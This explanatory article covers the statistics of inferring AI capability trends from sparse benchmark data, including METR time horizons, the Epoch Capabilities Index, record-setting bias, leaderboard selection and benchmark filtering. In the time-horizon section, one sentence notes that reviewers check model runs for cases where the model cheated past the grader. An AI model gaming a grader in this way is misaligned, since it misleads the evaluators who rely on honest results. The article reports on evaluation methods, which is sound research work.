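# Inferring AI capability trends from sparse and irregular milestone data

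## What does the record of AI progress consist of?

Researchers use a short list of dated observations to estimate how fast artificial intelligence is improving. Each observation may be a new model's score on a test, the point at which a test became too easy to be useful, or the first time a system solved a particular problem. Researchers fit a curve to these observations, read a growth rate from it, and often extend it into the future. The statistics are mostly introductory, but the data are difficult to work with because they cover only a few dozen models since 2019, at uneven intervals, on tests that seldom stay useful for long.

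### Scores, saturated tests and headline achievements

Most of the record consists of scores. For example, the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model scores 162.48 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that the research institute Epoch AI maintains. This was higher than any earlier model's score, so it raised the frontier, which is the best result that any model has reached up to a given date. The frontier is a running maximum, so it never falls. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (161.06) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (161.59) came out in July 2026 and didn't change the frontier because they scored lower than Claude Fable 5.

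A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and it is informative only while some models fail tasks that others complete. Once the leading models all score near the top, it no longer separates them. The field calls this saturation, and the date on which it happens is also an observation. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, stated in a notice dated 8 May 2026 on its chart *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours (explained below) are unreliable with the current set of tasks. We can infer from the notice that the best models had outgrown the test by May 2026, but not by how much.

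The record also includes headline achievements. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A proof of a long-open conjecture would also belong in this category. Such events provide a date and a success but no scale, so two achievements a year apart do not show whether the step between them was large or small. The public also tends to hear of these attempts only when they succeed.

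### Why the entries are few and uneven

Companies release models on their own schedules, so the milestones are unevenly spaced. Epoch AI counts 13 models that set a new ECI frontier between September 2024 and June 2026, starting with the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The gaps between consecutive models range from 16 to 104 days. More than a hundred other models in the same table never set a new frontier.

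Measurement adds further delays and gaps. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, has limited staff, and skips some releases. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, but METR didn't add it to the chart until June 2025. After its May 2026 update, the chart still had no figure for GPT-5.5, which outscored every earlier model on the ECI. METR warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

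Leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A saturated test can show little further progress, so a trend over five or six years has to combine several tests, or several editions of one test.

Some of the most informative evidence never becomes public. METR publishes a measurement only after the model is released, so its chart omits systems that companies keep internal. Even an outside evaluator with inside access may be unable to publish what it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

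### From three points to a doubling time

Suppose a quantity doubles every month, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts, the graph is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 8 to 16. Exponential growth, which is growth by a constant factor per month, therefore appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

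In an invented example, one model is released in month 0 and scores 1 hour on some measure, a second is released in month 5 and scores 2 hours, and a third is released in month 12 and scores 8 hours. The base-2 logarithms of these scores, which count doublings from 1 hour, are 0, 1 and 3.

| Month | Score (hours) | Doublings above 1 hour | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.17 |
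| 12 | 8 | 3 | 2.93 |

No straight line passes through all three points. The usual method, least squares, picks the line for which the squared vertical distances to the points add up to the smallest total. Its slope is

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 18.33 / 72.67 = 0.252 doublings per month,

where x is the month, y the number of doublings, and the bars mark averages. The doubling time is one divided by the slope: 1 / 0.252, or about 4.0 months.

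That figure depends heavily on the last model. The same formula would give a doubling time of 6.1 months if that model had scored 4 hours, and 2.9 months if it had scored 16. A careful estimate therefore includes a confidence interval, a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in, say, 95 of 100 repetitions. The interval covers only the sources of error that the procedure takes into account. For example, it may account for chance in which tasks the test contains but not for chance in which models a company released.

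### The time horizon

The best-known trend in the field, from METR, is measured in hours. These are the hours a person needs to complete a task, not the hours a machine runs. METR uses this human time as the measure of a task's difficulty, then finds the difficulty at which a given model fails half the time.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can grade. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.5. When it has no reliable timing, METR uses expert estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

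The model then attempts each of the same tasks six times, with software that lets it use tools. Reviewers check the runs for cases where the model got past the grader by cheating. This gives a success rate for each task, which tends to be high for short tasks and low for long ones but varies a lot among tasks of similar length.

Through that scatter METR draws a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure. It runs on the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write it is

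p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the point at which it crosses 50%. That h is the model's 50% time horizon. With invented values of h = 4 hours and β = 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, read off the same curve, is one hour.

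A model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks that it completes, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for four hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight than on software tasks.

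METR's chart shows task length on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold increase appears as an equal step, but there is also some doubt that these steps are equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from about 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

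Estimates of a single model's time horizon are imprecise, and they become less precise as models get closer to completing every task in the test. METR computes its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws tasks at random from its set, refits the curve, repeats this many times and keeps the middle 95% of the results. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the width to near-saturation. The set contains few very long tasks, and people guessed the lengths of many of those without timing anyone doing them.

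### The current figures

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. In January 2026 METR estimated the trend again with a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found a doubling about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023, or growth by a factor of about seven a year.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The models were weaker on work that calls for judgment. For instance, when METR had them design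 new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish, so METR's doubling times are best read as rates for tasks with a checkable answer.

The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, so models that never took the same test can be compared. Its points have no natural unit such as hours, and Epoch AI plots them on a linear axis, so the trend is expressed in points per year rather than as a doubling time.

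As of 1 September 2026, the ECI frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Here too, individual scores are less certain than their two decimals suggest. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to five to six months of progress at the current rate. It overlaps almost entirely with the interval for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, so identifying the frontier model is close to a guess. The slope through all 13 leaders depends much less on which of the two is ahead.

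### What rests on the slopes

On a logarithmic scale, a trend can be more reliable than its individual points. If METR's human testers all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be doubled, which would shift the whole line up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested such errors on METR's data. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The slope would be wrong, however, if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave its harder tasks to better people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that with the public data, and it is a plausible worry because most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

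Forecasters base their predictions directly on the slope. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and Cotra reasoned that a little under two doublings a year would bring it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for a faster recent trend and settled on a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A doubling time of 4.3 months would raise the same five hours to about 35 after twelve months.

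Forecasts of larger milestones also shift when the estimated pace of progress changes. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole staff of human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The assumed shape of the curve matters at least as much. In an earlier model from the same group, changing one parameter for how quickly growth outruns an exponential could move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

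Governments and companies have begun to tie decisions to the same quantities. Sarma and colleagues want public agencies to name observable triggers for revising their plans, such as the first AI systems to complete several-week software projects on their own. Some AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for the speed of AI progress itself. A planner waiting for a horizon to grow tenfold has about 14 months to prepare if it doubles every 4.3 months, and almost two years if it doubles every seven months.

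## Which models and results get into the record?

A doubling time describes the models in the sample, and that sample is not random. Companies choose which models to release and which scores to publish. Benchmark designers choose which questions to keep, and analysts often drop every model that did not set a record. Any of these choices can change the apparent pace of progress.

The resulting bias makes a trend's slope wrong by the rate at which the bias changes over time. A constant bias leaves the slope unchanged, as does a uniform error in METR's human times, but a bias that grows from 0 to 2 points over two years adds 1 point a year to the slope.

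### Records that come from chance

Suppose that AI made no progress at all, and that each new model's score were an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. The first model would set a record automatically, and the second would beat it half the time. Each of the first n models is equally likely to be the best of them, so the nth sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records is therefore

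1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n,

which is about 5.2 for n = 100. *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026) summarises the classical theory behind this result. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi proved that the record events are independent of one another, and the number of records grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 100 models to 200 adds about 0.7 records, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000.

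This gives a rough check on the ECI, where 13 of 115 models set a new frontier. Chance alone would produce about 5.3 records among that many models, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Thirteen is four standard deviations above that, so chance alone does not explain the number of records.

Chance can still raise the frontier. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87 above, and the best of 40 is 2.16 above. A field that releases 20 models a year instead of 10 therefore has a higher frontier even if its typical model is no better. This gives users a better top model if the models differ in ability, but if they are equally good and their scores differ only through measurement error, the top score rises without any improvement in the models.

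A constant number of releases per year affects the slope only briefly, because old models fall behind as the field improves and the frontier settles at a steady distance above the average new model. The slope does rise if the number of releases grows each year. For example, if individual models scattered around the ECI trend with a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure), a yearly doubling of releases would add about 1.5 points a year, roughly a tenth of the measured 14.

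In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) tracked the best result in nine domains, among them superconducting materials, Formula 1 racing and 385 AI tasks attempted by 10,439 algorithms. In all nine, records accumulated faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts, which is the rate expected from chance alone, but more slowly than if every attempt had the same chance of beating the current best. Records also came in bursts, and the longer a field had gone without one, the longer the next one typically took.

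Yin and Wang reproduce this pattern with a simple model in which some attempts start from scratch and others try to improve one component of the current best solution. Each success opens another component to improvement, so one record tends to lead to another until further refinements become hard to find.

Because records come in bursts, a short history is a poor guide to the long-run pace. If records were independent, the count in a field that averages 13 would typically fall within about 3.6 (the square root of 13) of that average. In the nine domains, the typical deviation grew in proportion to the average, so a slope measured over two busy years may mostly reflect a burst. Yin and Wang count attempts instead of months, but M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, found similar bunching by calendar year. In their detailed study of 29 capabilities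 of electronic components, 78% of the episodes of substantial improvement lasted a single year.

How often records are set also depends on who can see the best solution. In a series of programming competitions, contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when the leading solutions were open to everyone. In closed data-science competitions, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for everyone else fell roughly as 1/n. If closed AI companies behave the same way, the frontier increasingly reflects the progress of a few leaders, and the rest of the field could be moving at a different pace.

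### Luck in the top score

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of tasks, so it depends partly on luck. The model with the highest score is probably good, but it probably also had better luck than its rivals. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate of its ability the winner's curse.

If a model can solve 79% of the kind of tasks on a 500-task test, its score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If ten equally able models had independent errors of that size, the top score would be too high by an average of 2.8 points (1.54 × 1.8). The overstatement is usually smaller in practice because all the models take the same tasks, so an easy selection raises every score together and does not help one model overtake another.

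In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the inflation from task-by-task results. They ranked the models on a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, then measured how far the top model's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They averaged this excess over thousands of random subsets and scaled it down to match the full benchmark.

Xu and colleagues applied this to SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software-engineering tasks with 173 entries. The two tied leaders had scored 79.2%, which they estimate was 0.9 points too high. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test of only 50 tasks. The inflation falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

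To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on one half of each benchmark and scored the winners again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It only accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, and can't detect whether a model trained on the test questions or a developer withheld bad results.

These errors do not accumulate from one record to the next. If the leader's score is 0.9 points too high in January and again in December, the measured gain for the year is right, even if several steps in between were spurious. The slope is wrong only if the size of the error changes, for example because more closely matched models compete for first place or because researchers switch to smaller tests.

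### Fitting only the record-setters

The ECI slope of 14 points a year comes from a line through the 13 models that set a record on release. Leaving out all other models makes sense, since most are small, cheap or late and their scores reveal little about the limits of the technology, but it also affects the slope.

The first model in a series counts as a record whatever its score, but later models have to beat every earlier one, so early records are less selected than later ones. In the imaginary world without progress, with ten releases a month, the expected frontier would be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean after one month and 2.51 after ten. A line through the records would slope upwards even though models had not improved. Rapid real progress soon outweighs this effect, so it matters most for short series and tests on which scores rise slowly.

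A lucky record also keeps later models out of the sample. With slightly different luck, Claude Opus 5 would have scored just above Claude Fable 5 on the ECI and counted as a frontier model in July 2026.

The most serious problem arises when progress stalls. Six months without a record add no points to the sample, so the fitted slope does not change. An analyst can avoid this by recording the frontier at regular dates, even when it has not moved, or by including models that came close to the record. Epoch AI has compared four ways of preparing its data for this kind of fit.

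### Scores that developers keep private

Developers can also pick the best of several scores before they publish anything. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified anonymous models that companies were testing on the site between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 shortly before it released Llama 4, plus another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

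If a company tests many variants and publishes only the highest score, the expected value of that score is higher than that of a single test. Singh and colleagues and the leaderboard's operator disagree about how much higher. Singh and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for the simulated gain: about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. The first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second implies about 27.

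LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's spread was arbitrary. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as users cast new votes. The best of 50 normal draws averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a spread of about 5 points. Voting noise alone would produce a spread of about 6 points after 3,000 votes, so LMArena's estimate is consistent with the variants all being equally good.

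If the variants differed in quality, the winner would have a larger lead, and new votes would not remove the part that comes from quality. LMArena considers that part legitimate because a good leaderboard should help developers find their best model. That is a fair point about the released model, but a company that can test 27 variants on the site's voters can also select for whatever those voters happen to like, and such gains may not carry over to other uses.

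Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a company can still benefit from that noise if it can discard the lower score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

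In its first public reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this ignores the unpublished scores, which would help outsiders judge how well each company is doing. LMArena says any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena also planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

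Private testing raises a company's scores once, when the company adopts it. This makes the trend too steep while the practice spreads or the number of variants grows. Afterwards the scores are still too high, but the slope is right. Removing models from the site also makes a long series less reliable, because without new comparisons between old and recent models, the scores of the two groups can be compared only roughly. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had quietly stopped receiving votes, while the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

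The evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers tried several configurations of a model and reported the best one's score, which was consistently too high. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for such selection in real results. They compared models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks for which leading AI companies publish scores with those on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant evidence of selective reporting or of tuning models to the benchmarks. This kind of comparison could easily miss an effect of a point or two.

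Reports of headline achievements also tend to leave out failures. If a system has a 5% chance of solving any one open problem, a company that tries 20 problems has a 64% chance of at least one success. Trying problems ten times as fast with the same system would bring the first announcement about ten times sooner. Lists of historic milestones rarely give the number of attempts. To address this problem in benchmarks, *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes requiring each developer to submit one final model before anyone sees the tasks.

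### Questions chosen because models miss them

The selection discussed so far mostly makes scores too high, but benchmark designers often select in the other direction, since a test is most useful when current models fail it. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions, which the organisers tested on several leading models, rejecting any the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and expert reviewers narrowed these to the final 2,500.

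GPT-4o then scored 2.7% on the finished test and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues call these low scores "partially by design". They attribute the nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Google's Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Much of that rise must be real, but it began from an artificially low score.

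The randomness can be large. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of a thousand questions correctly. If designers ask each question once and keep only those it misses, it scores 0% on the questions they keep. If they ask those questions again, it scores about 50% without having improved. A trend must therefore start with scores from a fresh test of the finished benchmark, like Phan and colleagues' scores, not with the results designers used for filtering.

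A weak filter can let through questions that were never hard. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected questions that are easy for people. They tested each starting question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that every model answers correctly 97% of the time would pass this filter 46% of the time. They filtered the questions in May and June 2026, and by November the top five models scored 96% to 98% on the finished test. These scores are weak evidence of rapid progress, because some of the questions may have been nearly solved from the start.

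*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) shows how much filtering questions can change a model's score. It began with 2,665 questions about Taiwan, but the published version includes only the 1,696 that at least one of seven models had missed. A new model that took no part in the filtering scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the published one, which means it answered about 95% of the discarded questions correctly.

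Discarding those questions also widened the score gaps between models. All seven original models had answered every discarded question correctly, so a 10-point gap between two of them on the full set becomes 15.7 points on the published set. A trend measured in percentage points would be steeper by the same factor, 1.57.

Filtering can also lower the scores of the models used for it more than those of later models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an attempt to remove multiple-choice legal questions that a model could answer from the options alone. Researchers filtered the set until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items. The 31-point gap reflects both a difference in ability and the effect of filtering against Haiku, and the two scores alone don't show how much each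 contributes.

Some benchmarks are still filtered against current models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a collection of mathematics questions that accepts a question only if at most three of five current models can solve it. Tests built this way concentrate their questions just beyond what models could do when the test was made. The next few generations of models cross that range quickly, so scores rise sharply and then level off. A test with evenly spread difficulty would show the same improvement as a slower, longer rise.

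### Ungraded work and unreleased models

Benchmarks also favour work that is easy to grade. Phan and colleagues barred open-ended questions, the Leipzig collection does not accept proofs as answers, and Kelly and colleagues left out image generation. Developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers by rewarding correct answers, so progress on such problems may well be faster than on work that calls for judgment. METR's results on evaluation design suggest it is, but nobody can say by how much without a comparable series of scores for judgment-heavy work.

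The public record also lags behind companies' internal systems. A constant delay shifts the trend line later without changing its slope, but a changing delay alters the slope as well. For example, if the time between finishing a model and releasing it grows from two months to eight over two years, the public record for those 24 months covers only 18 months of actual progress, and the measured slope is a quarter too low.

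Release frequency has a similar effect. Suppose a company improves its best internal system by 14 ECI points a year and releases the latest version once a year. On average, the public frontier is half a year, or 7 points, behind the internal system. If the company starts releasing every three months, the average lag falls to six weeks, or less than 2 points. The switch raises the public frontier by about 5 points, so a chart of that period shows an acceleration even though the company's pace of improvement has not changed.

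### Which biases can analysts correct?

Some of these biases can be removed with data that already exist, but others require information that only the developers have.

| Source of bias | Effect on a fitted trend | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the top score | Mostly the level | Resample the tasks, as Xu and colleagues did |
| More releases each year | Steeper while the number grows | Compare typical new models as well as the best |
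| Fitting only record-setters | Steeper at the start; hides stalls | Add near-misses and dates without a record |
| Private variants | Steeper while the practice spreads, then only the level | Publish every score, or wait for new votes |
| Questions filtered against current models | Steeper after the filtering date | Test models on the discarded questions too |
| Only gradable work | Probably too steep for work as a whole | None without new tests |
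| Unreleased models | The level, or the slope if the delay changes | Completion dates from the developers |

Analysts could also relate capability to the resources behind it, such as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Knowing each model's compute would let them separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, and allow for companies releasing larger or smaller models than before. This requires capability and compute figures for the same models.

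### How much of the record is missing

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from the public record and concluded that this was impossible without strong assumptions. He then audited the record as it stood on 12 August 2026, checking whether an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon were available for each of 62 AI systems. Of these systems, 27 are closed (available only through their developers) and 35 are open-weight (anyone can download them).

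| | Both | Compute only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed systems (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight systems (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Only seven systems have both. Compute figures exist for every open-weight system in the sample but for only eight of the closed ones, none of them from 2026. A line fitted through the seven would describe a group of models that are clustered in time and whose compute happens to be known. Costa warns against treating the missing figures as missing at random, since whether a figure exists depends on the developer, the type of access and the date.

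The audit also shows that few organisations produce the evidence. Costa counted 71 substantive quantitative results, mostly benchmark scores, and 52 of them (73.2%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. He measured the concentration by summing the squares of the sources' shares, which gave 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the record is slightly more concentrated than if two equally large sources had produced it.

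The 73% figure probably overstates METR's share. METR has both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 of the systems, which makes 52 results. Each system's two horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they are hardly separate evidence. Counting each system once would leave METR with 26 of 45 results, or 58%. The main concern would remain, because all of METR's results depend on the same tasks and fitting method. A flaw in either would affect every result, and adding more models to the chart would not reveal it.

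Costa describes his data as an audit sample, not a census, and lists four systems he knows are missing. He chose systems partly for their relevance to the analysis he had planned, so the percentages can't be applied to AI research as a whole. METR measured DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model, in 2025, so the zero in the table does not hold for every open-weight system.

Among other remedies, Costa recommends regular tests of a fixed panel of open-weight models and replication by several laboratories. Such a panel would be useful for tracking long trends because the weights remain available. Researchers could run a 2024 model and a 2028 model on the same new tasks, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn a closed model.

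## What happens to a trend when its test fills up or is replaced?

Suppose this year's best model answers 40% of a test's questions correctly, and each year's new model multiplies the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.25. The yearly scores are 40%, 60%, 77%, 88%, 94% and 97%. The annual gain shrinks from 20 points to 3, even though the odds grow at a constant rate. A chart of the raw scores would show a slowdown, but only because the test is running out of questions that models get wrong.

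Analysts can correct for this by plotting the logarithm of the odds, or logit, instead of the percentage. On the logit scale, the step from 40% to 60% equals the step from 80% to 90%. But the correction also magnifies errors at high scores. A one-point error moves the logit by 0.04 at a score of 50% and by about 0.34 at 97%. The correction also depends on a perfect score being possible. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, even a flawless model scores only about 95%, and the trend flattens on either scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists such errors among the limitations of current benchmarks.

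Researchers eventually move on to a harder test. In early 2025, they moved from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, to Humanity's Last Exam. As the newsletter Understanding AI points out, the new test is clearly harder, but it is difficult to say by how much. Until someone works that out, if one model scores 90% on the old test and its successor scores 20% on the new one, the two scores can't be plotted on the same trend line.

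### Estimates near the top of a test

A time horizon isn't capped at 100%, but a test can still run out of tasks long enough to challenge a model. Time Horizon 1.1 has about 230 tasks, none of which would take a person more than 30 hours, according to a note METR published in March 2026. If a model still succeeds on many of the longest tasks, there are few observations beyond the point where its curve crosses 50%, so the estimate of that point depends largely on the curve's assumed shape.

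On the logistic curve, a model's 50% and 80% horizons are related by

50% horizon = 80% horizon × 4^(1/β),

where β is the steepness of the curve. Suppose the short and medium tasks firmly establish that a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. With β = 1 its 50% horizon is 8 hours, but with β = 0.7 it is 14.5 hours. Results on much longer tasks would show which value is right. Without them, the estimate of β depends heavily on how the model does on easy tasks.

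METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, then refitted the logistic curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were at least as good on every task. A logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours.

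METR's own software had also been making the curves too shallow. The program was supposed to find the values of h and β that made the observed results most likely, but it also penalised large values of β in proportion to β². Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty shortened the estimated 50% horizons of weak models and lengthened those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% fall corresponds to about six weeks of progress.

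Other reasonable curves also tend to give lower figures for recent models, reducing the 50% horizon by up to 35%. METR tried about ten alternatives on Opus 4.6. One caps the success rate at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on an easy task affects the fit less. Another assumes no particular shape and averages the success rate over tasks of similar length. The reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon.

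METR compared the curves by hiding one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. A logistic curve with a single slope (β) for all models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed this when they re-estimated METR's horizons. The shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. METR's figures imply that the shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. The well-known estimate of 12 hours comes from a method that predicts unseen results slightly less well.

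### A few tasks can move the estimate

The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, so a developer could have trained on them. METR found that leaving these tasks out changed the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but reduced it by 40% for Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Most of that difference came from five public machine-learning research tasks that METR's suite takes from a benchmark called RE-Bench. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. In these tasks, the model has to make a program or a training run as fast or as good as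 possible, and Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly strong at that kind of work. The gain is therefore probably real, but with so few long tasks in the suite, a strength in one type of work can add almost five hours to the horizon.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of 4. Some tasks are among the longest in the suite because someone overestimated their length, which makes the estimated horizons of the strongest models too long.

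METR tried two corrections. The first, capping every task at 8 hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. For the second, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. METR considers this result very uncertain and cannot rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

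Some corrections raise time horizon estimates instead. METR calculates task lengths from successful human attempts only, which makes a task look shorter than it is if many people gave up on it. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the estimates rose by 28 to 47%.

Most of these estimates for Opus 4.6 fall within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so none of them shows that the published figure was wrong. However, METR's corrections mostly lower the estimates for the newest models and leave the older ones nearly unchanged. Such errors have little effect on a slope fitted over several years, which is consistent with ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times moved by less than 10%, but they have a much larger effect on the apparent pace of the last few months. For Opus 4.6, the gap between 12 and 7 hours is about three months of progress.

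Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual horizons. METR (2026) explained that the models' results are correlated, so an unusually easy set of long tasks raises all their horizons together. But even comparisons become difficult at the top of the suite, as Cotra found with Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian report that the last model on the Time Horizon 1.1 chart was Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026.

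### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

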